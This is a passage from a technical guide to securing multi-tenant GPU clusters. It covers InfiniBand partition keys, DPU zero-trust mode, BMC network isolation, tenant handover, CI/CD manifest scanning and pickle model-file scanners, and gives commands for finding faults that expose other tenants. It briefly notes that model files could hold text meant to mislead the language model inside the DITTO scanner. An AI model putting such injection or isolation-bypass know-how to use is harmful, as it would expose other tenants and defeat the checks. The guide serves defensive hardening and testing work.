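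| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Sensitive changes to the fabric's central directory, such as adding or deleting records |

A partition key has 16 bits. The lower 15 are the partition's number, and the highest is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. In partition 0x2601, for example, a full member has the key 0xa601 and a limited member has 0x2601. Two machines can communicate if their partition numbers match and at least one of them is a full member, so two limited members can't reach each other.

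Every fabric also has a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to communicate with the machines. Its key is 0xffff for full members and 0x7fff for limited ones. A tenant wrongly given 0xffff can send packets to every other machine in the default partition, including those that the provider has correctly made limited members.

The cards and switches don't check the partition key on subnet management packets, which configure the fabric. The management key protects these packets instead, so a provider needs both keys.

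### A new partition beside the old one

On one provider's cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that their machines had a new partition key, 0xa601, but the default key, 0xffff, was still active. The provider had also configured the SA_Key incorrectly. A standard query to the fabric's directory returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed the names of other customers and of internal partitions. The testers stopped there, so they didn't establish whether they could have read anyone's data.

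This mistake is easy to make because creating a partition and restricting the default one are separate tasks. In the forum thread *How to configure Partition Key (PKey) to isolate different tenants' traffic*, an administrator had set up two partitions and couldn't understand why the isolation didn't work. The key table in the post lists the new key, 0x8020, followed by 0xffff.

Nanos and colleagues told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* instead recommends making tenants' machines limited members of the default partition. This is probably the safer fix, since the machines can still reach the subnet manager but not each other. Changing the SA_Key may not hide the directory, because the subnet manager also answers many requests without a key unless the operator turns on an additional restriction.

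### Nodes in two partitions

On another cluster, the testers' four machines were correctly set up as full members of their own partition, 0x7001, but were also full members of the default partition. The machines couldn't reach one another with `ibping`, InfiniBand's basic connection test. However, the testers could list 80 machines on the fabric.

The two partitions probably don't explain the length of the list, because tools such as `ibnetdiscover` use subnet management packets, which ignore partitions, and this provider had set no M_Key. Nanos and colleagues attribute the failed connections to the partition settings, though they don't trace the exact cause. The provider had to correct the InfiniBand configuration before the testers could continue.

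The article also covers at least one test from November 2025, before the main audit. A provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase its sentence about visible endpoints because it could damage the brand. The team said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025, and the only fact SemiAnalysis corrected was the month of the test. The testers are therefore unlikely to have misread what they saw.

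### Commands that show the fault

An operator can check for both faults from a tenant's machine. Most of the commands come from infiniband-diags, a standard package that a tenant with administrator rights can install.

| Command | Correct result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -hv 0x0000 /sys/class/infiniband/*/ports/*/pkeys/*` | The tenant's own key and 0x7fff | 0xffff, or another tenant's key |
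| `saquery` | An error, or only the tenant's own machines | Other customers' hostnames |
| `ibnetdiscover` | An error, or nothing beyond the tenant's own card | A map of the fabric |
| `ibping -S` on one machine, then `ibping ADDRESS` on another, with the first machine's fabric address | Replies | No reply between two machines of the same tenant |

The last test matters because a fabric can pass the first three and still not work. Someone may then make every machine a full member of the default partition again to get a customer's job running.

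The results can mislead in two cases. A card in Ethernet mode also lists 0xffff, but the value means nothing in that mode. If the InfiniBand card is a DPU that runs its own operating system, `ibnetdiscover` works only on the card, so you can't conclude anything from its failure on the server.

### Settings for a shared fabric

Many operators run the subnet manager through NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). These lines in its file gv.cfg limit membership of the default partition and give each port a random management key:

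```
[MngNetwork]
default_membership = limited

[SubnetManager]
m_key_per_port = true
global_m_key_seed = 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF
```

The subnet manager's own file, opensm.conf, needs these:

```
m_key_protection_level 2
m_key_lease_period 60
sa_enhanced_trust_model TRUE
periodic_key_update 1440
```

The long value in gv.cfg makes the subnet manager choose a random number. UFM can overwrite some settings in opensm.conf when it starts, so the management key belongs in gv.cfg. If `ibnetdiscover` works for tenants again after a restart, the key may be in the wrong file.

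At protection level 2, even reading a device's settings requires the key. NVIDIA's *Security Features* warns that this also stops diagnostic and monitoring tools that don't have the key. Level 1 keeps those tools working, but lets tenants map the fabric. The third line limits directory requests made without the SA_Key, a restriction that is off by default. The subnet manager silently drops forbidden requests, so a program that depends on them may stop working, and the administrator has to look for the reason in the subnet manager's log. The last line renews the management keys every 24 hours on devices that support it.

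The lease period balances security against recovery. If a port receives a wrong key and the subnet manager doesn't respond within the 60-second lease period, the port drops its protection so that another manager can take over. An attacker who could crash the subnet manager might exploit this, so a standby manager is also a security measure.

A provider can also block subnet management packets at the server's network card, using `mlxconfig -d DEVICE s SM_DISABLE=1` on every machine that doesn't run the subnet manager. A tenant with administrator rights could reverse this setting, so NVIDIA advises providers to also turn on its Secure Host feature.

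Tenants may also be able to falsify a card's identity. NVIDIA's security guide says that an untrusted card could report a false identifier, although an introductory NVIDIA article calls this "nearly impossible" because the identifier is built into each card. The remedy is a file that lists every device and its expected connections. The provider has to update the file whenever it replaces a card, or the subnet manager won't configure the new one.

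All of this depends on UFM, since anyone who controls it can change the partitions. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* lists an authentication flaw, CVE-2026-24170, that could let someone on an adjacent network run code on the UFM server. In August 2026, Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)*, a Canadian government notice, reported vulnerabilities in multiple versions of UFM. Operators should keep the UFM server away from tenants and include it in the patching procedure.

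### The computer on the network card

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs are network cards with their own processor, Linux operating system and management port. In the mode providers normally use, all traffic between the server and the network passes through a virtual switch that the card controls. Providers enforce firewall rules and keep customers separate at this switch, because a customer with administrator rights could turn off a firewall that runs on the server itself.

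A network card can enforce rules on a customer only if the customer can't control the card. By default, BlueField DPUs run in what NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls host-trusted mode, where the server's administrator also helps manage the card. That is usually sensible in a company's own data centre, but the customer is often the administrator in a rented cluster, so the default gives control to the person the rules should restrict. The alternative is zero-trust mode.

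| | Host-trusted | Zero-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Default for BlueField DPUs | Yes | No |
| Can the server's administrator install a new system on the card? | Yes, through a private link called RShim | No, if the provider has disabled RShim |
| Can the server's administrator replace the firmware? | Yes | Restricted |
| Can the server's administrator turn the card into an ordinary network adapter? | Yes, unless the provider has locked this | No |
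| Who manages the card? | The server's administrator and the provider | The provider, from the card or its own management controller |

Setting the card to act as an ordinary adapter is a simple way around the rules, because it turns off the card's own processors and everything that runs on them. NVIDIA sells other BlueField cards, called SuperNICs, that start in this state. With those cards, the network's switches have to keep customers separate.

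To turn on zero-trust mode, the provider runs this command on the card, not on the server:

```
mlxprivhost -d /dev/mst/DEVICE r --disable_rshim
```

The provider should add three more options to the same line. `--disable_port_owner` stops the server from taking ownership of the network port, `--disable_counter_rd` stops it from reading the hardware counters, and `--disable_tracer` blocks the card's tracing function.

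Most of the restrictions take effect at once, but NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* notes that RShim stays open until the next power cycle. An operator who skips the power cycle may see the new mode in the settings while RShim still works.

Running `sudo mlxconfig -d /dev/mst/DEVICE q INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE` on the server shows the mode. In zero-trust mode the output line begins with "RO", for read-only. "ENABLED(0)" without "RO" means host-trusted mode. The next check is to install the RShim driver and look for `/dev/rshim0`, which shouldn't exist. The driver is needed for this check because without it the file may be missing even though the link is open, and a customer could install the driver later.

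Nanos and colleagues found this link on at least one server, but they checked only a handful of providers, too few to estimate how common the mistake is. Once the mistake is corrected, administrators can no longer repair a faulty card from the server, so they need a working management connection to each card.

The card keeps its software when the provider reinstalls the server, because the installer writes only to the server's disks. In host-trusted mode, one customer could install an altered system on the card that would then control the next customer's traffic.

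Zero-trust mode also can't correct flaws in the card's software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a critical flaw that may let a user run code on a ConnectX or BlueField card. This requires access only to a virtual function, the share of a card given to a virtual machine, so customers without a whole server may be able to exploit it. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports another flaw from July 2026, in the part of BlueField-3 that presents virtual network devices. Both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, so card firmware needs the same patching deadlines as the container toolkit.

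### What a management controller can do

A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators repair a server remotely. They can turn the power on and off, see the screen, use the keyboard, change the start-up settings and install firmware, even when the operating system isn't running.

An intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can use it to take over the server. NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which many server makers use, and found 18 vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains how they moved from the BMC to the server. They used the remote screen and keyboard to change how the operating system started, which gave them a command line without any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which normally allows only signed software to start, was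 off on that machine, but they showed that an intruder could turn it off through the BMC.

In 2026, Cisco disclosed a simple flaw in the BMCs of several of its server series. They mishandled requests to change a password, according to the company's advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). Anyone who could send the BMC a crafted web request could change any user's password, including an administrator's, and log in as that user. A strong password did not protect against this, so until the update the only defence was to keep untrusted users from reaching the BMC.

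runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from several manufacturers, including Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Fujitsu. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans for this research found 86,000 BMCs on the public internet. runZero has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that finds such devices. An exposed BMC isn't necessarily vulnerable, but there is no good reason to put one on the public internet.

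### The rule for the management network

Every baseboard management controller (BMC) should be on a separate management network that neither the internet nor any tenant can reach. Administrators should connect through a VPN from a short list of addresses. Nanos and colleagues found that they could reach BMC networks from their customer accounts, and that this access revealed information about other tenants.

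The provider should also prevent BMCs from connecting to one another. A server's administrator can often send commands to its BMC over a connection inside the machine. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* warns that whoever compromises the server or the BMC therefore gains control of the other. A customer who took over one BMC this way would already be on the management network, behind its firewall.

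Running `sudo ipmitool mc info` on a tenant's server tests the internal connection. If the command displays details of the BMC, the connection is open. Some BMCs let the provider restrict or disable this connection, though monitoring programs on the server may then lose their temperature and fan readings. Running `curl -k -m 5 https://BMC_ADDRESS/redfish/v1/` from the same server tests the network. Any reply, even a refusal, means the tenant can reach the BMC.

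Provisioning software can also expose BMCs to attack. Ironic, the part of the OpenStack cloud platform that installs physical servers, has to control their BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-54423, that let a user with permission to install a server send arbitrary commands to its BMC. Isolating the management network would not have stopped this, because Ironic was allowed to use that network. Versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1 fix the flaw in their respective release series.

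### Handing a server to the next tenant

A former tenant may have altered more than the disks, so the provider should treat every returned server as compromised. At $3 per GPU-hour, each hour these steps keep an eight-GPU server out of service costs $24 in lost rent, plus staff time if they aren't automated.

1. Wipe the disks. Disconnect the server from the tenant networks and remove it from the old tenant's partition first. Many data-centre drives encrypt everything they store and can delete the encryption key within seconds, which makes the data unreadable. Overwriting takes longer. At 2 gigabytes per second, a 7.68-terabyte drive needs about 64 minutes. To test the wipe, write a known text to the drive beforehand and search the whole drive for it afterwards. A common mistake is to wipe only the system disk and forget the fast local drives where training jobs keep their data.

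2. Reinstall the DPU and then the host. The card should come first because the host's installation files may pass through it. Use the card's own management port, since an intruder may control the server. Install both the card's system and its firmware, turn on zero-trust mode, and switch the power off completely before going on. If files the old tenant left on the card are still there, the reinstallation has failed.

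3. Verify the firmware. Compare the versions on the BMC, motherboard, GPUs and network cards with the list of approved ones, and use attestation where the device supports it. A version number alone isn't proof, because altered firmware can report any number. The BMC's own signature check may not be enough either. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, recounts how researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix for a flaw in this check. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a further bypass after another incomplete fix. An attacker needs a way to start an update, for example by tricking an administrator, but the altered firmware then survives a restart. If a check fails, take the server out of service. Specialists can rewrite the firmware chip directly, which takes longer but doesn't rely on the suspect BMC.

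4. Replace the keys. Change the BMC passwords, the server's login keys and any storage or monitoring credentials the old tenant could have read. Check the provider's own access as well. On the cluster where 80 machines were visible, a single provider key gave administrator access to every machine, so anyone who stole it would have controlled them all. Then assign the new partition. This is the one step for which NVIDIA gives a time. According to NVIDIA, UFM's security profiles reduce the set-up of a fabric from hours or days to minutes. The choice of profile matters, since NVIDIA lists full protection of management packets only for "Secured Bare Metal Cloud", not for plain "Bare Metal Cloud". Where NVIDIA's provisioning software manages the fabric, it reverses partition changes that someone makes directly in UFM. This corrects mistakes, but it can also undo an emergency repair, so administrators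 should make the change in the provisioning software.

5. Test from inside the new tenant. Log in with the rights the customer will have and run the checks for the fabric, the DPU and the BMC. Then try to reach a second test tenant over both networks, because some faults appear only between two tenants. Finish with a short job across all the customer's machines, which would have revealed the broken connections in the two-partition case. Save the results with the date, so that staff can later tell whether a fault existed at the handover. If a test fails, the customer should wait, even if the contract has already started.

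## Scanning code, images and configuration before deployment

An operator can fix and test a setting on a server and still lose the fix at the next deployment, which copies the old setting from a file. Scans in the CI/CD pipeline check these files after each change. They can't replace tests on running machines, because faults such as an open fabric partition don't appear in any file the pipeline reads.

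### Where each scan runs

A runner is the machine that runs a pipeline's steps, and a gate is a check that stops a change if the check fails. Several scans may be able to find the same fault, but it is usually easiest to fix when the earliest scan finds it, because nobody has built on the mistake yet.

| Point in the pipeline | What the scan reads | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, when a developer saves a change | The changed files | Passwords and keys in plain text |
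| Pull request, when colleagues review the change | Lists of software libraries, and configuration files | Libraries with known flaws, root containers, open network settings |
| Build | The finished container image | Flaws in system packages, files left in the image by mistake |
| Registry, where images and models are stored | The same images again each day, and model files | Flaws published since the build, models that can run code |
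| Admission to the cluster | Each object just before Kubernetes accepts it | Privileged pods, unsigned images, changes that skipped the pipeline |
| After deployment | The live cluster and its machines | Old drivers, manual changes, open ports |

A secret scan should run on the developer's computer as well as on the server, because once a key reaches a shared repository, it stays in the history even if someone deletes the line, and the owner has to replace it. Encoded keys are harder to find. Kubernetes stores passwords in objects called Secrets, whose values are in Base64, which anyone can decode. According to *Kubernetes*, a guide to the Trivy scanner, Trivy detects only plain-text secrets, so it would miss a key encoded this way. A simple rule is to reject any file in the repository that defines a Secret with values in it.

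Teams often use Kustomize to adapt one set of Kubernetes files to several environments. Trivy reads the base files but not the overlays that adapt them, so if an overlay makes a private service public in production, the scan will still pass. Teams can avoid this by running `kustomize build` first and scanning its output.

Model files usually reach a server by a different route from code. A pipeline that starts when code changes won't run when someone adds a new model to the company's model store, and a server that downloads its model from the internet at start-up bypasses every scan. The company therefore needs to scan models when they enter the store, and servers should load them only from there.

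Admission is the only check before deployment that also covers people who type commands by hand, including intruders. It can also verify image signatures. Kyverno's *Verify Image*, a sample rule for a Kubernetes policy tool, checks an image's signature against a public key before the cluster downloads the image. If the pipeline signs only images that have passed its scans, the cluster can reject all others. The signature shows where the image came from, but the image may still have flaws the scans missed.

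### A manifest with four faults

A manifest is a file that tells Kubernetes what to run. The following one starts a vLLM server and gives it a public address:

```
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: chat-model
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: chat-model}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: chat-model}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: server
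        image: vllm/vllm-openai:latest
        args: ["--model", "MODEL_NAME"]
        securityContext:
          runAsUser: 0
        resources:
          limits: {nvidia.com/gpu: 1}
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: chat-model
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  type: LoadBalancer
  selector: {app: chat-model}
  ports:
  - port: 80
    targetPort: 8000
```

The server runs as root (`runAsUser: 0`). Its image has the tag "latest", which can point to a different version later. The second object defines a cloud load balancer, which normally has a public address, and the file doesn't set an API key.

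Common scanners report the first two faults under their standard rules. Checkov, which scans configuration files, has one rule for containers that run as root and another for image tags that are missing or "latest". KubeLinter had both checks in its default set, according to the Go documentation site pkg.go.dev (2022). Trivy also reports the "latest" tag and containers with a low user ID, such as root's 0.

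| Fault | Checkov | KubeLinter | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | CKV_K8S_23 | `run-as-non-root` | Set `runAsNonRoot: true` and an ordinary user number |
| Floating tag | CKV_K8S_14 | `latest-tag` | Name the image by its digest |
| Public load balancer | Custom rule | `exposed-services`, off by default | Use `type: ClusterIP` and put an authenticating proxy in front |
| No authentication | Custom rule | Custom rule | Set a key, and let the proxy check each caller |

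A fixed tag such as `v0.19.0` satisfies Checkov's rule, although the image's owner can still move the tag to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image, and someone has to change it for each update. Kyverno has a ready-made rule that requires digests, *Require Images Use Checksums*, but the sample is in "Audit" mode, in which Kyverno records a violation and lets the image run. A team that copies the sample unchanged may wrongly believe that it blocks images without digests.

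The other two faults are harder to detect because a load balancer isn't a mistake in itself. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Embrace Kubernetes Security With Checkov’s Graph Connections* points out that you can't tell from a Deployment alone whether its load balancer and network policy are correct. In the example, one object contains the unprotected server and the other the public address. Checkov can follow the connections between objects, but someone still has to write down which combinations the company forbids.

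Ready-made rules vary in strictness. Turbot's *Containers should not be exposed through a forbidden service type* flags every load balancer. GuardMap, a little-known scanner, flags only those that don't restrict which addresses can connect. Kyverno's *Disallow NodePort* would accept the example because it forbids a different way of exposing a service.

The following rule takes GuardMap's approach. It uses Kubernetes' own policy format, available since version 1.30, so the cluster needs no extra software:

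```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-open-load-balancer
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["services"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.type) || object.spec.type != 'LoadBalancer' ||
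      (has(object.spec.loadBalancerSourceRanges) &&
      size(object.spec.loadBalancerSourceRanges) > 0 &&
      object.spec.loadBalancerSourceRanges.all(r,
      r != '0.0.0.0/0' && r != '::/0'))
    message: "List the addresses that may use this load balancer."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-open-load-balancer
spec:
  policyName: no-open-load-balancer
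  validationActions: [Deny]
```

To test the rule, a reader can save the first manifest as `chat-model.yaml` and run `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f chat-model.yaml`. Kubernetes should refuse the Service and display the rule's message. The same command should succeed after someone adds `loadBalancerSourceRanges: ["10.0.0.0/8"]` to the Service's `spec`. The pipeline can run this command against a small test cluster for each pull request, so the same rule works at both points.

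The rule doesn't stop someone from listing two ranges that together cover the whole internet, and it doesn't affect services that already exist. Some cloud providers' load balancers ignore the list. The rule also rejects internal load balancers until their owners list some addresses.

A scanner could check for the missing key by requiring the variable VLLM_API_KEY wherever the image's name contains "vllm". This rule is weak because it would accept a server whose /invocations path works without the key, and reject one that relies on a well-configured proxy. Sending the running server a request without a credential is a better test.

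### Published baselines

A team can take some of its rules from the *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published as version 1.2 in August 2022. Trivy's *Kubernetes Compliance* describes a report that checks a cluster against this guidance, including whether containers run as root, can change their own system files or have privileged access. A scan of manifests can't confirm that a team follows the guidance on reviewing logs and using separate networks.

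The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a more detailed benchmark, with editions for particular Kubernetes versions. Scanners cover its controls unevenly. pipeline_check's *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark* lists five of that scanner's checks for the control on pod security settings, but only one for the control that limits the cluster-admin role to where it is required. A scanner can list who has the role, but a person has to decide who needs it. A report that a cluster "passes CIS" should name the edition and list the controls that nobody has checked.

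Neither document was written for InfiniBand or Slurm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers such systems in Special Publication (SP) 800-223, which divides a high-performance computing system into zones for access, management, computing and storage. A companion, SP 800-234, adapts NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing. These two publications are more useful for designing the cluster than for writing pipeline rules, because they describe which zones should be able to reach each other.

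Baselines and scanners both go out of date. Checkov's list still begins with rules for PodSecurityPolicy, which Kubernetes removed in version 1.25, so those rules have nothing to check on a current cluster. Writing the source and version next to each rule makes it easier to find rules that need review.

### What blocks and what warns

A gate that often stops harmless changes teaches people to work around it. A finding should therefore block a change only if it is usually right, the harm is serious and the developer can do something about it. These are reasonable starting rules:

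| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A password or key that works | Block, and replace the key |
| A model server that runs as root or privileged | Block |
| A load balancer open to every address | Block |
| A model file that can run code | Block until someone has converted or reviewed it |
| A flaw that attackers already use, with a fix available | Block |
| Another serious flaw with a fix | Warn for two weeks, then block |
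| A flaw without a fix | Warn, and look for a setting or firewall rule that prevents the attack |
| Missing CPU limits or health checks | Warn |
| A scanner that crashes, times out or can't read a file | Block |

Severity scores alone are a poor basis for blocking a deployment, because sources rate the same flaw differently. Cyera rates Ollama's memory leak CVE-2026-7482 at 9.1 (critical), while OSV rates it 8.8 (high) under a newer version of the same scoring system. Red Hat rates it "Important". A scanner set to block only critical flaws would stop this one or let it through depending on which database it uses.

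Gates can also stop urgent repairs. If a vulnerability database lists a serious new flaw overnight, every build may fail the next morning, including one that fixes a different problem in production. In that case, a named person should be able to approve a single deployment, with the reason recorded.

#### Exceptions that expire

Some programs need rights that a rule forbids. A project that connects GPUs to Kubernetes records these exceptions in *trivyignore*, a list of rules that Trivy should skip. A comment above each entry gives the reason, for example that some start-up containers need privileged access. These comments are good practice, but the entry for root containers has no end date and isn't limited to one file, so it would also hide a new root container that nobody had approved.

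Trivy accepts an end date in this file. After the date in the following line, it reports the flaw again:

```
CVE-2026-7482 exp:2027-01-31
```

Trivy's YAML version of the file can also limit an exception to certain paths. Each exception should have an owner and expire within about 90 days. If most exceptions are renewed with the same text, either the rule doesn't suit the project or nobody is reading the exceptions.

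#### A project with many old findings

If a team turns on a scanner and gets 400 findings, reading them at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. A gate that blocked deployment on every finding would stop work for days, so the team can introduce the gate gradually.

1. Run the scanner without blocking for two weeks. `checkov -d deploy --soft-fail` reports every finding in the directory `deploy` but lets the pipeline continue. Remove rules that produce mostly false alarms.

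2. Fix the dangerous findings at once, however old they are. An open load balancer or a working key is just as useful to an attacker if it has been there for years.

3. Save the rest as a baseline. `checkov -d deploy --create-baseline` writes the current findings to a file, and `checkov -d deploy --baseline deploy/.checkov.baseline` then reports only new ones. From this point, new findings can block.

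4. Reduce the baseline at a fixed rate. At 20 findings a week, 400 take 20 weeks. The file should only ever get shorter. If it grows, someone has probably created it again to get a failed change through, so changes to it need a second person's approval.

### Flaws without a CVE

A scanner that matches CVE numbers can't report a flaw until that flaw has a number. Ollama's developers fixed CVE-2026-7482 on 25 February 2026, but they didn't label the release as containing a security fix.

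Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives the sequence of events. The developers asked the Cyera researcher who had found the flaw to request a CVE. The researcher warned them that an unmarked fix would leave operators exposed. The researcher then wrote to MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, on 2 March and again on 26 March, but MITRE didn't answer. On 26 April the researcher turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVEs. Echo assigned one two days later and published the flaw on 1 May.

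That was 65 days after the fix. The entry in OSV, whose database many scanners use, is dated 4 May, 68 days after the fix. Throughout this time, a scanner that relied on CVEs would not have flagged a vulnerable Ollama server, though anyone who read the public source code could have noticed the fix.

Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, from August 2026, reports that assigning identifiers to other flaws in local AI software also stalled for months, and that developers closed several of the company's reports without a fix.

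An operator can reduce the risk by limiting how far a model server may fall behind the newest release. For example, the pipeline could warn when the server is 14 days behind and block deployment after 30. This rule would have triggered a warning about the old Ollama version around 11 March, seven weeks before the CVE, but it also means more updates to test. Installing each release on its first day is also risky, as the malicious LiteLLM versions showed, so waiting a few days is a sensible compromise.

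A published CVE can mislead if the remedy is a setting. GitLab's entry for the Ray flaw that the optional token addresses lists no solution, so a scanner that uses it will report a 2.52.0 cluster even if the operator has turned the token on. A gate that skips flaws without a fix, as many do to reduce noise, will let the cluster through even if the token is off. The pipeline therefore has to check for `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` directly.

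### How well model-file scanners work

Most scanners for model files look for pickles and check the functions each pickle calls against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Pickles are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3 per cent of them, including one model with 7.2 million downloads a month.

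Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four such scanners and their own, ModelShield. ModelShield runs the model in isolation and records its system calls. The tests used 252 harmless and 84 malicious files from an earlier study. Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are real, and recall is the share of malicious files that it finds.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Disguised attacks found, of 29 | Malicious models found on Hugging Face, of 41 | Median time per model |
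|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 82% | 89% | 9 | 12 | 2.3 s |
| PickleScan | 83% | 94% | 14 | 23 | 0.07 s |
| Fickling | 0.8% | 2% | 18 | 33 | 0.06 s |
| ModelAudit | 47% | 98% | 19 | 38 | 2.5 s |
| ModelShield | 100% | 56% | 29 | 41 | 12.3 s |

The disguised attacks used three methods. Some replaced a well-known dangerous function with a less familiar one that does the same thing. Others put the pickle in a compressed or outdated package that the framework can open but the scanner can't. The last four used TensorFlow's own functions to read files or run commands. ModelScan and ModelAudit flagged some of those four, but Ali and Case didn't count these detections because both scanners raised the same alarms for harmless models.

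ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 live models is weak evidence of its accuracy, because ModelShield was the tool that found them. In a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 models and inspected everything they flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had detected five. ModelShield also had low recall in the first test, but 23 of the 37 files it missed did only harmless things when run, such as displaying a message, and others needed Windows or software that wasn't installed. A real attack could go undetected for the same reasons, or by waiting until the test is over.

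#### Why most alarms are false

Precision depends on how rare malicious files are. If p is the share of files that are malicious, r the recall and f the share of harmless files that the scanner flags, then

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

A quarter of the test files were malicious. PickleScan found 94 per cent of those and flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless files, so 83 per cent of the files it flagged were malicious (its precision). If only 8 files in a set of 10,000 were malicious, the same scanner would find seven or eight of them and raise about 634 false alarms, a precision of roughly 1 per cent.

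The check on 10,000 live models had a similar result. The scanners together flagged 565 models, of which 557 were harmless. Reviewing all 565 at ten minutes each would take 94 hours. A large model store can't review every alarm, though a company that downloads a few models a month can.

#### Two studies with different results

Qin and colleagues tested three of the same scanners on 1,051 files, including nearly all the malicious files that Ali and Case used. Both studies found that Fickling flags almost every harmless file. But Ali and Case report that it detected only 2 of 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues report that it missed only 1.2 per cent of those it could scan. Differences in the version or in how each team ran it may explain this. The results for PickleScan also differ. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 28.7 per cent of harmless files, but 21 of their harmless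 files had already been marked as unsafe by Hugging Face, so their set was probably harder than average to classify.

Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed none of the malicious files, but they counted only files that a scanner could read. None of the three scanners could read seven malicious files in unusual packages. A pipeline that accepts unreadable files would let all seven through, so it has to block any file that causes a scanning error.

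The same study presents its own scanner, DITTO, which simulates a pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model. This helps with functions such as Python's `getattr`, which both harmless models and attacks use. DITTO found all 92 malicious files, raised false alarms for 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones, and took about 4 seconds per file.

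DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves. Another risk is that a file could contain text meant to mislead the language model. The researchers tested this once, and DITTO still recognised the attack.

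#### A gate for model files

Scanning can't establish for certain what a pickle is meant to do, so allowing only formats such as safetensors and treating every pickle as an exception is more reliable. Teams can convert the exceptions in an isolated environment. Where conversion isn't possible, running a fast scanner and then a tool like ModelShield covers more than either alone, because the fast scanner reads code that may never run and ModelShield doesn't depend on a list of function names.

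Comparing a file's size with its description takes almost no effort. Ali and Case found a live model described as needing about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes and opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

The team needs to test the gate itself, and can do so with a pickle that calls `os.system` with `true`, a command that does nothing. The pickle is harmless, but any pickle scanner should report it. The test should cover the same pickle packed in every format the team accepts, and the gate should stop each one.

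### Faults outside the files

A cluster can be insecure even if its repository passes every scan. Nanos and colleagues audited GPU providers and found one running Docker 29.1.3, although version 29.5.1 had fixed a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. The same provider's CUDA, network card firmware and runc, the program that starts containers, were also out of date, and a customer who scanned only the container images would not have found any of these problems.

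| Fault | Why a file scan misses it | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|
| A manual change | The file still contains the correct setting | Compare the live cluster with the files every day |
| Old drivers or firmware | They are on the host or the card, not in the image | Run `cmax audit security` on each type of machine |
| Wrong fabric keys | They are in the subnet manager | Query the fabric from a tenant's machine |
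| Live exposure | It depends on the firewall, proxy and cloud settings together | Send a request without a credential from outside |

`kubectl diff -f chat-model.yaml` detects manual changes by comparing the manifest with the cluster, and returns code 1 if they differ. It can't show an object that exists only in the cluster, such as a load balancer someone created by hand for a test. `kubectl get services -A` lists every service, and any LoadBalancer service that isn't in the repository needs an explanation. Trivy can also scan a running cluster for known flaws, secrets and bad settings.

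The cmax tool takes a few minutes to run, but it can check only what a customer can see. It can't detect, for example, whether a provider reinstalls its network cards between tenants, so SemiAnalysis interviews providers and their customers to find out.

### Testing without a GPU for every change

Ordinary runners have no accelerator, so they can read a manifest and build an image but can't test whether the driver works with the image's version of CUDA or whether the container toolkit starts the container safely. Those tests need the same scarce hardware as paid work, so it makes sense to run the other checks first and reserve GPUs for changes that need them.

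1. For every change, scan the files and run the server-side dry run. A test cluster on an ordinary machine is enough, because Kubernetes doesn't look for a free GPU during a dry run. This takes a few minutes and would catch all the manifest's faults except the missing key.

2. When the image changes, open it on an ordinary runner and read its versions:

```
docker run --rm --entrypoint python3 IMAGE \
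  -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__, torch.version.cuda)"
```

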